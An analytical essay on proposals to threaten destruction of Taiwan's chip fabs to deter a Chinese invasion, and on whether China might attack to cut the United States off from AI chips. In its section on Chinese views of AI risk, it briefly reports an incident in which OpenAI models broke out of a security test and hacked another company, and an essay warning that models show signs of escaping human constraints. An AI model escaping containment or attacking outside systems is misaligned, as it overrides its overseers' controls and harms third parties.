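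On 8 May 2023, Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, responded to Moulton by saying that the armed forces have a duty to defend the island's people and resources and would not tolerate anyone bombing its facilities, even for defensive purposes. Hioe (2023), writing in the Taiwanese magazine *New Bloom*, called an American attack on TSMC an act of war that Taiwan would resist by force, and complained that Moulton ignored what Taiwan itself might do.

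The next day, Premier Chen Chien-jen said the Douyin clip had taken Moulton out of context. Politicians from both the governing and opposition parties made similar complaints, and some suspected a Chinese influence campaign.

Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, agreed in an interview with the American programme *60 Minutes* that the chip industry acts as a silicon shield, but said that if war came, TSMC would be destroyed along with everything else. His prediction doesn't depend on a demolition plan like the broken nest proposal, so if Chinese leaders believe him, they already expect a war to destroy TSMC.

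### Beijing's answers

The Chinese government first responded that it doesn't want unification for the sake of semiconductors. On 15 January 2025, Chen Binhua, a spokesman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, commented on Colby, saying that some Americans see TSMC as "a piece of meat on the chopping block", to be destroyed if they can't have it, according to Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'* (2025). He called this a warning to the people of Taiwan that relying on the United States would bring them more harm.

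Chen was speaking to Taiwan's voters, so his remarks tell us little about how Chinese leaders weigh the loss of the fabs. They do show a drawback of making the threat in public. CFR calls such talk a gift to the Chinese Communist Party's propagandists.

An August 2026 commentary from Hupan Kanju, a Beijing-linked social media account that writes about Taiwan, deals more directly with what China would do with TSMC. The commentary, as summarised by yam News, proposes three assurances for the company and the Taiwanese public after unification. China would protect TSMC's property, its freedom to manage itself and its ability to build up technology. TSMC would gain closer access to the mainland market, and smaller firms and ordinary households would share in the benefits.

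The commentary is weak evidence of official thinking, since nobody in government signed it. But it suggests that some people close to Beijing see a working TSMC as one of the benefits of unification, whatever officials say about semiconductors. The three assurances also seem designed for a company whose engineers have stayed and whose fabs are intact. They cover what TSMC and its staff might fear from China, but not whether ASML and other foreign suppliers would keep serving the company.

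### What "Deterrence Gap" keeps and changes

McKinney and Harris returned to the subject in *Deterrence Gap* (2024), a monograph much gloomier than their article. They put the chance of a Chinese invasion within ten years towards the upper end of a range from 51% to 80%, though only 10% of specialists in a survey they cite thought an invasion likely. One of their main reasons is that they expect new American, Japanese and Taiwanese weapons to reduce China's military advantage from about 2030, which gives Beijing a reason to act before then.

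McKinney and Harris think Washington's 2022 export controls on chips were a mistake because they left China with less to lose from TSMC's destruction. They think the US should have kept China dependent on Taiwanese chips for as long as possible. They also expect a country that can neither make the chips nor buy them to be more tempted to take them, so they say the silicon shield has become a "Silicon Magnet".

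In 2021 the threat to destroy the fabs was meant mainly to deprive China of chips it was buying, but by 2024, with L shrinking, it was meant mainly to keep China from capturing working fabs. The newer version makes sense only if Chinese leaders think they could run captured fabs, and McKinney and Harris argue that they might. They call it "deeply naive" to assume that China could seize the fabs and fail to make use of them. About a tenth of Taiwan's expert chip workforce had already moved to the mainland, they write, and bribery and coercion could win over much of the rest. They also doubt that other countries would cut the fabs off. The point about workers is reasonable, but China would still need spare parts for the EUV machines, which engineers in Taiwan couldn't supply.

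"Broken Nest" never said that Beijing wants Taiwan for its chips, so Beijing's denial doesn't rebut the paper. Its proposal was meant to change the costs and benefits of invading at a particular time, whatever the origin of China's claim to Taiwan.

The monograph keeps the threat of "scorched tech" and a bloody insurgency, and adds that Taiwan should be ready to wreck its own ports and airports before an invader can use them. It now treats these threats as a temporary "bridge" to stronger deterrents. It argues that the most decisive of these would be a Taiwanese reserve force able to keep fighting indefinitely, especially in the cities. It also calls for the United States to have more long-range bombers and attack submarines by about 2030, and for Japan to keep its older submarines in service longer. The recommendations leave out missile strikes on mainland fabs and approval of allied nuclear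 weapons. They keep the reassurance, including a proposed presidential declaration that the United States will not station forces permanently in Taiwan.

In 2021 McKinney and Harris wanted to move away from denial, but much of this returns to it, with Taiwan in the leading role. McKinney told ChinaTalk that a successful invasion would become impossible if Taiwan turned its nominal reserve into a real one. He counted 1.5 million reservists and nearly 200,000 regular troops, so by his rule of three attackers for each defender, China would have to land more than five million soldiers. The estimate depends on training and arming all those reservists, and McKinney says their present quality is unknown. In *Closing the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait*, McKinney and Hinck (2025) continue in this direction, arguing that modest changes can strengthen deterrence without radical political steps.

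*Deterrence Gap* also lists nine developments that would count against its forecast. Three or more would reduce the authors' confidence, and five or more would prove them wrong. One of the nine is that China builds a supply chain for leading-edge chips that doesn't depend on the United States. If America still relied on Taiwan at that point, they write, China could itself use the threat of TSMC's destruction to force Washington into a settlement.

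## Whether a threat to destroy the fabs would deter

McKinney and Harris wrote in 2021 that Chinese leaders "must absolutely believe" an invasion would end Taiwan's chip industry, or the threat to destroy the fabs will fail. Convincing them would be hard, because the threat would be carried out only after it had failed to prevent a war. China might also believe the threat and invade anyway, and making the threat publicly could weaken Taiwan in other ways.

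### Why Taiwan might not go through with it

Once Chinese troops have landed on Taiwan, destroying the fabs would still deny them to China but could no longer prevent the invasion. It would also put tens of thousands of people out of work and wreck the industry that Taiwan would need to pay for rebuilding. Taiwan's leaders will want to keep the fabs if they expect to win, and may hesitate to destroy them even if they expect to lose, because the people left under occupation will need jobs. Chinese leaders can follow this reasoning before the war starts and conclude that Taiwan is bluffing. McKinney and Harris acknowledge the difficulty, calling it a paradox that Taiwan can avoid carrying out such threats only by making them believable.

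Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, expect China to see a threat to demolish the fabs as weak, and find a threat of sabotage more believable. Engineers could contaminate the mirrors in the EUV machines or spoil the photomasks, the patterned plates that carry a chip's design. TSMC could make new masks if Taiwan won, so ruining them would harm Taiwan much less than blowing up a building. But an occupier with chip designs of its own could also make new masks, so ruining them would do China less harm too.

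Taiwan would also have to decide when to destroy the fabs. Yadav and Reason suggest waiting until defeat is near, so that Taiwan doesn't cripple its industry in a war it could have won. But Chinese troops might reach the fabs first, and Yadav and Reason admit that they don't know at what stage Taiwan would be nearly beaten but still in control of the fabs. If China's forces came close to the 14-hour target that McKinney and Harris heard about, Taiwan's government would have to decide within hours, when it would know least about how the war was going.

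China would try to influence the decision. In a war, it could make promises like those in the Beijing-linked commentary that yam News summarised, and threaten anyone who damaged the fabs. The government might not have the last word, because engineers inside the fabs could disable machines on their own initiative, as Yadav and Reason point out, or refuse an order to do so.

### Who would give the order

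An automatic device would avoid most of these hesitations. If nobody could override it, China would have nobody to threaten or bribe once the war began. The pressure would come in peacetime, because Taiwan would suffer most of the losses from an explosion and chip buyers around the world would suffer much of the rest, so both would want the government to remove the device. Eric Chan, a US Air Force strategist who debated McKinney and Harris on a podcast, said that any Taiwanese leader who advocated destroying TSMC would be badly hurt politically.

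The device would also have to distinguish an invasion from a smaller attack. Yadav and Reason cite an analysis in which China proceeds in stages, taking Kinmen and other small islands near its coast, then the Penghu Islands in the strait, and finally Taiwan itself. If the device went off when Kinmen fell, Taiwan would lose its most important industry over an island that has no fabs. If it went off only when Chinese forces landed on Taiwan, China would have time between stages to look for a way to disable it.

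Ministers could judge such cases better than a machine, but destroying the fabs would hurt the people who elected them. China could pressure the ministers, TSMC's managers and the engineers at once, and would need only one group to give way.

The threat is easier to believe because an American president would be destroying another country's factories. The United States would lose its main source of AI chips, but the fighting would probably have stopped production already, and the Arizona fabs will reduce the loss as they grow. Kumar (2026) writes in *Why chips have become the world’s most contested resource* that American plans for a crisis have also included sending troops to protect the fabs. Those troops could presumably destroy the fabs before leaving.

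China could press the U.S. president to hold back by threatening to widen the war. American missile strikes on Taiwan would make the United States a combatant, which McKinney and Harris designed their strategy to avoid. A president already fighting to save Taiwan would have a different reason to hold back, since bombing the fabs would show the Taiwanese that Washington expected to lose. Yadav and Reason think even American advice to destroy the fabs could lead Taiwan to expect little direct help.

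### Oil wells, a fleet and iron mines

Defenders have destroyed their own property in past wars even when they suffered badly for it. In January 1942, Dutch troops set fire to the oil wells on Tarakan, an island off Borneo, before Japanese forces captured it. The Japanese then sent two captured Dutch officers to Balikpapan, the next oil port, to warn that Japanese forces would kill the Dutch there if anyone damaged its oil installations. The Dutch wrecked the installations anyway, and Japanese troops later murdered about 80 prisoners and civilians. In February, Japanese paratroopers landed at Palembang, on Sumatra, to seize two refineries before the defenders could destroy them, and took one with little damage.

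These demolitions denied Japan some of the oil for a time, but they didn't deter it. Japan's planners had expected damage and brought oil crews and equipment with them, and by 1943 output was back to roughly three-quarters of its 1940 level. Demolition would do more lasting harm to a fab than to an oil field, but the case shows that an attacker who expects demolition may attack faster and use its best troops to seize the site before the defenders can destroy it.

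O'Brien compared destroying the fabs with Britain's attack on the French fleet, which was meant to keep the ships out of German hands, not to act as a deterrent. The Royal Navy attacked the French warships at Mers-el-Kébir, in Algeria, on 3 July 1940, after Germany had defeated France. The attack killed more than 1,000 sailors, and O'Brien told Semafor that Churchill, who loved France, called it his hardest decision of the war. Kumar reports that many people now consider the attack a model for dealing with TSMC.

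Britain's 1940 attack on the French fleet makes an American threat more believable, since it shows that a government will destroy a friend's assets if it fears an enemy will use them. But the attack led France's new government to break off relations with Britain, and it may not have been necessary. When German troops came to seize the French ships at Toulon in November 1942, the crews sank them, as the French navy's leaders had promised in 1940. If Taiwan's engineers were as determined to keep the fabs from an invader, the United States would not need to bomb them.

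Sweden offers the best example of deterrence. McKinney and Harris cite its threat during the Second World War to destroy its iron ore mines, which supplied Germany's arms industry. Germany occupied Denmark and Norway in 1940 but never invaded Sweden. However, Sweden kept selling Germany ore for most of the war, so an invasion would have risked ore that Germany could already buy. We can't tell how much the threat and the sales each contributed to keeping Germany out. If the sales mattered, Sweden's experience supports continuing to sell chips to China as well as threatening to destroy the fabs.

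The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* rejects the comparison with Sweden because Germany threatened Sweden for its ore, whereas China also has ideological and historical reasons for wanting Taiwan. The article adds that China attacked islands held by Taiwan's government in the crises of 1954–55 and 1958, before TSMC existed. This is a strong objection, because destroying a mine can remove most of the reason to invade only if the attacker mainly wants the mine.

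### What a believed threat could change

The sum for comparing attack with waiting, P + rW + D − L − C, shows how much a threat to the fabs could achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking Taiwan is worth 30 to Chinese leaders politically (P) and that running its fabs would be worth 40 (W). They put their chance of running captured fabs (r) at 0.2. Depriving the United States of chips is worth 5 (D), China's present supply from Taiwan is worth 15 (L), and the other costs of war come to 40 (C). The value of attacking rather than waiting is then

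30 + (0.2 × 40) + 5 − 15 − 40 = −12

so China waits. Now suppose that Taiwan threatens to destroy the fabs, and Chinese leaders think it 90% likely to do so. They could run the fabs only in the remaining 10% of cases, so r falls to a tenth of its old value, 0.02:

30 + (0.02 × 40) + 5 − 15 − 40 = −19.2

The threat makes attacking less attractive by 7.2. If Chinese leaders were certain that Taiwan would carry it out, the reduction would be 8, which is all of rW. That is the most the threat can remove, however large the explosion. The table shows the results for other values of r and P.

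| | No threat | Threat believed at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | −12.0 | −19.2 |
| r is 0.03 instead of 0.2 | −18.8 | −19.9 |
| P is 45 instead of 30 | 3.0 | −4.2 |
| P is 60 instead of 30 | 18.0 | 10.8 |

If Chinese leaders already think that foreign suppliers would abandon captured fabs, r might be about 0.03. The threat then adds only about 1, because they had little hope of running the fabs. The main weakness of the proposal is that promising to destroy the fabs achieves less as the evidence that captured fabs would stop working gets stronger.

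The threat changes China's decision only when attacking and waiting are almost equally attractive. With the original r, P must be between 42 and about 49. Below 42, China would wait even without the threat, and above 49, it would attack despite it. With r at 0.03, the range is only about 1 wide. If Taiwan declared independence and P rose to 60, the threat would make invading less attractive, but China would still prefer it to waiting. An increase in D would have the same effect as an increase in P, since destroying the fabs removes neither.

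Harris might object that this calculation overlooks the purpose of the threat, which he described in the podcast as withholding chips that China depends on. The calculation already subtracts L for any attack, because a war would probably stop the fabs whatever Taiwan did. But demolition could make the loss last longer. If the fabs survived the war and the suppliers returned, China might get chips again within a year or two, whereas new fabs would take much longer. The threat of demolition therefore adds some deterrence, though less as L shrinks.

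According to Defense Priorities, the strength of a deterrent depends on how severe the threatened harm is and how likely it is to follow. For the fabs, these two factors conflict. The more Taiwan would lose by carrying out the threat, the less reason China has to believe it. A threat of sabotage that would harm Taiwan less is easier to believe, but the damage would also be easier to repair.

### Whether Xi would count the cost

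Chan thinks the threat might have worked better on an earlier generation of Chinese leaders. Like Denny Roy, he cites the crackdown on Hong Kong as a case of Beijing putting politics before money, and he adds Xi's crackdowns on the technology industry and private education. Chan considers food and fuel more important than chips to the Communist Party's survival in a war. He also argues that Chinese planners have largely "baked in" the loss of TSMC, since the fighting would probably hit its fabs anyway.

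Harris replied that the threat would replace possible damage with certain damage. He also cited a *New York Times* report in which American intelligence officials said Xi was concerned about access to Taiwan's chips and took it into account in deciding his policy. This is more direct evidence of how Xi sees the chips than anything Chan offered, though it is second-hand and doesn't show how much weight Xi gives them.

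McKinney replied that the party bases its claim to rule on prosperity as well as unification, so it would struggle to justify its rule if the penalties made it miss its targets for 2049. But people often accept hardship in a war that they would blame on their government in peacetime, so the party might stay in power even if it missed those targets. McKinney also corrected Chan's claim that China already made much of its own supply of chips, citing an industry report that Chinese suppliers met only about 10% of the country's demand.

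Chan proposed deterring China by threatening to destroy large parts of its navy and missile forces and to cut off its fuel and food. Harris answered that this means threatening a third world war and would come close to an American alliance with Taiwan. Chan accepted that it would be a world war but said he wasn't calling for a nuclear attack. McKinney added that a firm American guarantee would give Taiwan less reason to spend on its own defence.

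In March 2022 Roger Cliff, a professor at the Army War College, commented on Chan's dispute with McKinney and Harris. He agreed with Chan that losing the chips would matter little compared with the other losses from a war, since China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year. That comparison probably understates the chips' importance, since a missing chip can hold up a product worth far more than the chip itself.

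Cliff's deeper objection was to predicting China's decision by weighing its losses against its gains. China already trades freely with Taiwan, he argued, so political control would bring mostly symbolic benefits, and an outsider can't calculate how much loss Beijing would accept for them. He also doubted that a government weighs losses and gains as one rational person would. A leader who seemed to be losing Taiwan for good might fear removal by his colleagues, and would then accept almost any loss to the country. In their article, McKinney and Harris had already conceded that China might one day invade regardless of the losses, but they pointed out that its leaders had tolerated the status quo for decades and had other "core interests" to protect.

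The National Interest cites a recent case in which repeated warnings about sanctions failed to deter Vladimir Putin from invading Ukraine in 2022. One failure doesn't show that threats of economic punishment never work, since we rarely notice the wars they prevent. But it suggests that Chinese leaders might expect foreign governments not to carry out their threats, which is a good reason to prepare any sanctions in advance, as McKinney and Harris proposed.

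Despite his doubts, Cliff thought the proposal had some merit because anything that makes an invasion worse for China helps to deter it. He would combine it with forces able to defeat an invasion. Unlike McKinney and Harris, he believed the United States could maintain such forces without an all-out arms race.

### What the threat could do to Taiwan's defence

Cliff's argument works only if the threat leaves C, the other costs of invading, unchanged. In the original example, the threat makes attacking less attractive by 7.2. If it also made Taiwan less willing to resist or the United States less likely to help, C would fall, and a fall of more than 7.2 would leave Taiwan worse protected than it was without the threat. With r at 0.03, a fall of just over 1 would have the same effect.

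David Sacks, an Asia specialist, argues against the threat in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*. He considers it unnecessary because the United States could stop captured fabs from working by barring its companies from supporting them. He also thinks it helps Beijing persuade people in Taiwan that Americans see them as pawns, which could make them less willing to fight and more open to a settlement on Beijing's terms. In March 2023 China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, publicly asked why the United States was secretly drawing up a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan".

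Chinese propaganda on this theme began soon after McKinney and Harris published their article. The SOAS China Institute's *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips* (2023) reports that from December 2021 the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab found 2,900 suspicious items from Chinese actors or accounts, many of them about TSMC. In September 2023 the Taipei Times reported a study of 84 stories told in Taiwan to encourage distrust of the United States. In 2021 the stories were mostly about Washington ignoring Taiwan's interests, but the focus later shifted to an alleged American plan to destroy the island. Organisations controlled by or tied to Beijing helped spread most of the stories.

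Some of this would probably have happened without the article. The phrase Qin used came from a separate rumour in February 2023, which Columbia Political Review's *The Irony behind the Rise of “America Skepticism” in Taiwan* traces to Garland Nixon, a host on the Russian state station Radio Sputnik. A Taiwanese politician repeated the rumour on television and introduced Nixon as a renowned Washington journalist. Still, the article's appearance in a US Army journal must have made such stories easier to believe.

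There seems to be no published poll asking people in Taiwan whether they would support destroying the fabs. *Majority in Taiwan opposes TSMC tech transfer to U.S.* (Lu, 2025) reports that 84.8% of respondents to a February 2025 survey opposed transferring TSMC's 2-nanometre process to the United States. People who object to sharing the technology with an ally are unlikely to want that ally to destroy it. Many also believe that the chips protect them from attack, as PTS's *Morris Chang Talks With CBS 60 Minutes* reports, and may think that a plan to destroy the fabs would remove that protection.

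Trust in the United States has fallen. TVBS News cites surveys in which 40.5% of respondents held negative views of America, up from 24.2% in July 2024, and 59.6% called it untrustworthy. These surveys don't show that talk of destroying TSMC was responsible, and researchers at the German Marshall Fund put more emphasis on the company's expansion in America. There is also little sign that distrust has made people less willing to fight. In March 2026 the Taipei Times reported that willingness to defend Taiwan remained high in an annual survey, even though confidence in the United States had declined. Answers to peacetime polls may be a poor guide to what people would do in a war, but so far there is better evidence for Sacks's claims about the propaganda than for those about its effects.

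According to The National Interest, demolition would hurt Taiwan more than China because it would undermine the island's economic and political survival. McKinney and Harris answered a similar worry by arguing that carrying out all the threats they proposed would harm people in Taiwan far less than a great-power war fought on and around the island. That comparison is fair if the threat replaces such a war. But if China won quickly, people in Taiwan would compare demolition with an occupation in which they still had their jobs.

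Yadav and Reason add that the United States would have less material reason to drive out an invader once the fabs were gone. Harris had described the same trade-off more favourably. He said Taiwan's leaders use the chip industry to give other countries a reason to defend them, while he and McKinney wanted to use it to keep China out. It can't serve both purposes equally well. American leaders already know that the fabs would probably stop in a war, which makes the conflict between these purposes smaller, but demolition would end any hope of restarting the fabs soon after a victory.

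Most of these political problems come from making the threat public, and Taiwan can't keep it secret without giving up the deterrent effect. Sacks's alternative avoids much of this difficulty. If supplier states agreed in advance to stop supplying captured fabs, and told China so, they could lower r without asking Taiwan to destroy anything. They could also resume supplies if Taiwan survived. But China might hope to persuade them to resume supplies after a conquest too, which would be impossible if the fabs had been destroyed.

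In the Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC*, Chan instead suggests that Taiwan respond to pressure short of war by quietly delaying chip exports to China or slowing TSMC's expansion in the Chinese city of Nanjing. These measures would harm Taiwan much less than demolition, and Taiwan could deny them and stop them when China backed down, so China would have more reason to believe that Taiwan would use them. But the Nanjing plant was expanding its output of 28-nanometre chips, which Chinese companies can make for themselves, and export controls have since blocked the sale to China of many of the advanced chips that Taiwan could have held back.

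## Attacking to cut the United States off from AI chips

A threat to destroy Taiwan's fabs mainly deters an attacker who wants them to keep running. In August 2025, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, two researchers in Washington, argued that China might also want the fabs to stop running.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote that American AI companies lead partly because they have better chips, nearly all of which come from Taiwan. American export controls keep most of these chips from China. Chinese leaders might come to believe that the United States was about to gain a lead in AI that China could never close. An attack on Taiwan could cut off the chips for everyone, and China would lose less AI computing power than the United States because it had been getting fewer of them. They still expect politics to matter most in Beijing's decision. In the sum comparing attack with waiting, they are describing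 a large D that adds to P, since one war might both bring unification and even up the AI race.

Roy describes, but rejects, a stronger version of the theory, in which the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) forces China to attack even if it has no other pressing reason. AGI means AI that equals or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, comes close to this version in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). He thinks that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI with Taiwanese chips, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise consider. He blames the export controls for this danger.

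Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of AI, offers a little evidence. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), computing power was the leading factor in China's actions towards Taiwan in around a third of the most recent games, and Chinese forces invaded and took TSMC's fabs. American companies then fell well behind. But these players seem to have wanted the fabs for China, so the harm to America was mostly a side effect. A game about an AI race also encourages players to treat AI as what is most worth fighting over.

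### How much American AI depends on Taiwan

The premise about American dependence is the best supported. American labs depend on TSMC even more than the world as a whole does, because the main AI chips that TSMC doesn't make are Huawei's, and American labs don't train their models on those.

American AI companies also depend on other Taiwanese companies. Hsiao points out that AMD's Helios, a rival to Nvidia's AI systems, relies on Taiwanese firms such as Advanced Semiconductor Engineering, which packages chips, and Wistron, which builds servers. Some of these firms have plants abroad, but an American company that found another chipmaker would still have to replace many other suppliers.

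CNAS's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) argues that America can't let its chief rival control "the industrial base on which that race depends". CNAS wanted to dissuade President Trump from treating Taiwan as a bargaining chip at his summit with Xi in May. Chinese planners can also read the article as a description of where American AI is most vulnerable.

The argument also depends on China losing less than the United States. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that an invasion would set Western AI back far more than Chinese AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick give evidence that the controls have left China short of chips. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that China had limited computing power, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek later delayed a model because it didn't have enough. But because China is short of chips, it can't easily spare the ones it still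 gets from Taiwan, whether it buys them under licence or rents them abroad.

### How long American labs could carry on

An attack would stop the supply of new chips, but existing chips would keep working. In *The Geopolitics of AI Chips will Define the Future of AI*, Toews (2023) expected the price of computing time to soar after a cut-off. He thought small companies might no longer be able to afford it, while OpenAI and Google would still have enough to continue their research. The attack would therefore do the least harm to the large companies, which presumably worry Chinese leaders most.

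A cut-off might work slowly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that American companies have 100 units of AI chips and Chinese companies have 15. A war stops all new supply to the American companies, while Chinese fabs add 6 units in the first year and double their output every year after that. China's stock then grows to 21, 33, 57 and 105 units, overtaking America's in the fourth year. If Chinese output stays at 6 units a year, China needs more than 14 years to overtake America. War would make doubling output difficult because China's fabs still depend on foreign suppliers.

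The United States would also get some new chips from other manufacturers. Toews thought in 2023 that Samsung would need years, at best, to match TSMC's output of AI chips. When Samsung began making 3-nanometre chips, only 10 to 20% of them worked, compared with as many as 80% of TSMC's. Samsung and Intel have since caught up technically, but they would need to expand enormously, and Nvidia would have to redesign its processors to suit their production methods.

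TSMC's fabs in Arizona could contribute sooner if American companies could package the chips outside Taiwan. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in July 2026 that American capacity was unlikely to match TSMC's in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). Hsiao cites shortages of labour and water, and doubts that the Arizona plants will make much difference before the AI race reaches a decisive stage. But the plants could matter without matching Taiwan's output, because the United States would only have to make or buy more chips than China to stay ahead of it after a war. A tenth of TSMC's 2025 output of AI chips would have exceeded Huawei's entire production that year.

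*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) nevertheless predicts that an invasion would delay the most powerful AI by years if it came before companies had built enough hardware. American labs that were a year away from a decisive breakthrough could probably reach it with the chips they had, while labs that were fifteen years away would have time to build fabs elsewhere. An attack on Taiwan would be most useful if the breakthrough were perhaps three to eight years off, and Chinese leaders would have to be confident of that timing before relying on an attack to prevent it.

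A leader who thought the breakthrough was closer would have more reason to attack the computers used for AI. Triolo suggests that uncertainty about who was ahead could lead either side to consider cyberattacks or military strikes on the data centers that train the best models. A military strike on American soil would risk nuclear war, but a cyberattack might be deniable. Chinese leaders who were desperate about American AI might therefore not attack Taiwan.

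### How Chinese leaders speak of advanced AI

A large D also requires Chinese leaders to believe that AI could decide the contest between the two countries. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick said in 2025 that it was debatable whether Xi thought AGI was near, because China's political system is opaque. Most of the evidence that has appeared since suggests that he has other priorities.

The American journalist Derek Thompson interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026). One of them, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, said Xi sees AI as something that improves many industries at once. China's main AI policy is called "AI+", as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus scientific research. Sheehan thinks the leadership now cares more about AI than about any other technology but, unlike many Americans, doesn't treat every new result as a sign that AGI is close.

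Chinese officials also distrust some American warnings about AI. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart than about AI acting on its own. China had just dismissed a week of American warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering". Her later column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), adds that Beijing sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Officials who think the warnings are a trick are unlikely to act on them by starting a war.

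The official Chinese tone on AI risk may be changing. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. Qing wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing also wrote that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop goals that people didn't intend and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post adds that some readers see the essay as the journal's own view, not a change of policy.

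Qing does not mention Taiwan or warn that the United States is about to dominate China. He complains that certain countries have imposed repeated export controls and split the AI supply chain, but the harms he describes are a widening gap between rich and poor countries and a loss of trust between the great powers. He proposes cooperation, starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. An earlier commentary on the journal's website, Zhong Yan's (2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, discussed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and hacked another company. Zhong blamed America's market-led approach for insufficient attention to safety, but concluded that countries must keep developing and using AI while speeding up their efforts to govern it.

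The Qiushi essay could still support a motive for depriving the United States of chips, one that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't discuss. A leader who took the essay's warning literally might fear American AI because nobody could control it, whichever country it was supposed to serve, and might see cutting off the chips as self-defence. So far Beijing has responded with diplomacy. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

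China's AI companies are more interested in AGI than its leaders appear to be. Thompson cites a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed himself to building AGI. In jacquesthibs's view, Chinese companies increasingly take AGI seriously but give less thought to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) likewise judge that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Company founders don't decide whether to invade Taiwan, but they can influence what the party's leaders believe about AI. Those beliefs could change quickly after a dramatic American advance.

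### Why demolition would help this attacker

If China attacked to deprive the United States of chips, Taiwan would advance that goal by destroying its own fabs. China would not need to capture a working fab or persuade ASML to service it. It might not even need to win, since a failed invasion that led Taiwan to destroy the fabs would still cut American AI companies off from Taiwan's chips.

D equals qV, where V is the value to China of cutting off America's supply for long enough to matter and q is the chance that an attack does so. A demolition threat lowers r, the chance that China could run captured fabs, but it also raises q, because fabs that survived the fighting might otherwise be supplying American companies again after a year or two.

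Take the same invented numbers as before for the political value of taking Taiwan (30), running its fabs (40, with r at 0.2), China's present supply (15) and the other costs of war (40). Now let V be 30 and q be 0.7. Without a threat, the value of attacking rather than waiting is

30 + (0.2 × 40) + (0.7 × 30) − 15 − 40 = 4

so China attacks. If Chinese leaders think that Taiwan is 90% likely to destroy the fabs, r falls to 0.02 and q rises to 0.97:

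30 + (0.02 × 40) + (0.97 × 30) − 15 − 40 = 4.9

The threat has made attacking slightly more attractive. In general, a threat has this effect whenever (1 − q)V is greater than rW. The left side is what China gains when demolition makes America's loss certain, and the right side is what China loses by giving up the chance to run the fabs. If r is only 0.03, as it might be if suppliers are expected to stay away, the right side is close to zero and the same threat adds about 7 to the value of attacking.

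These results depend heavily on q. If the fighting alone were 95% likely to cut America off for long enough, demolition could add little to China's gain. With r at 0.2, the threat would then reduce the value of attacking by about 6, though not below zero in this example. With r at 0.03, it would make almost no difference. Demolition would also prolong China's own loss of Taiwanese chips, which this calculation leaves out. But the threat can't remove D under any of these assumptions, and a high D is most dangerous when the other terms nearly balance.

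The automatic trigger that McKinney and Harris suggested would be especially risky. If China wanted to cut the United States off from chips, it wouldn't have to conquer Taiwan if it could set off the trigger with a feint, such as a small landing or a convincing false alarm. Taiwan would then destroy its own main industry, and China's losses would be far smaller than in a full invasion.

China could also bomb the fabs without landing any troops. It would get D but not P, while still facing sanctions and possibly war with the United States, and people in Taiwan would be even less likely to accept unification. This makes a separate attack on the fabs less tempting than an invasion that serves both aims. Deterring such an invasion depends mainly on Taiwan's defences and the other harms China would suffer in a war. Fan reported that David Feith, the former White House official, told a forum in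 June 2026 that Taiwan's role in AI was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future, but warned against spending too little on asymmetric defence, meaning weapons that help a small force resist a large one.

### Reasons China might still wait

Hsiao thinks that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance less for Beijing than for Washington. China wanted the island long before modern AI, and when Xi met Trump in May 2026 he called Taiwan "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations". Roy goes further, saying that China won't accept the risks of a war over any economic or technological issue. Hsiao's point is compatible with Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument, since D might still be enough to make China attack if P alone had brought it close. Roy's claim is harder to reconcile with their argument, but in his examples, Hong Kong and Tiananmen Square, China put politics ahead of money. We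 can infer little from them about how China would react to a technology that its leaders thought could decide the balance of power.

A more serious difficulty is that China isn't far behind. Hsiao acknowledges that the gap is hard to assess, but reports that most estimates put the American lead at months and that a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, alarmed Washington and Silicon Valley in July. China's leaders have little reason to think they are falling behind for good when their companies are this close. They might think so if America's much larger supply of chips began to widen the gap, so chips are a better warning sign than the latest test scores.

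Chinese companies also benefit from American progress. Martin Chorzempa, an economist interviewed by Thompson, says they see themselves as "fast followers" who can build on American work on safety and security. An attack that slowed the American labs would also slow the Chinese companies that learn from them. That lowers V, at least until China wants to take the lead.

Many specialists doubt that AI would give any country a decisive advantage. Sheehan told Thompson that experts on nuclear security find it hard to believe that a superintelligent system could disable another country's nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that even superintelligence would have difficulty overcoming countermeasures, and others who expect spying to keep any advantage from lasting. But they also warn that AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments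 could reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Belief in American dominance could be just as dangerous if it were mistaken.

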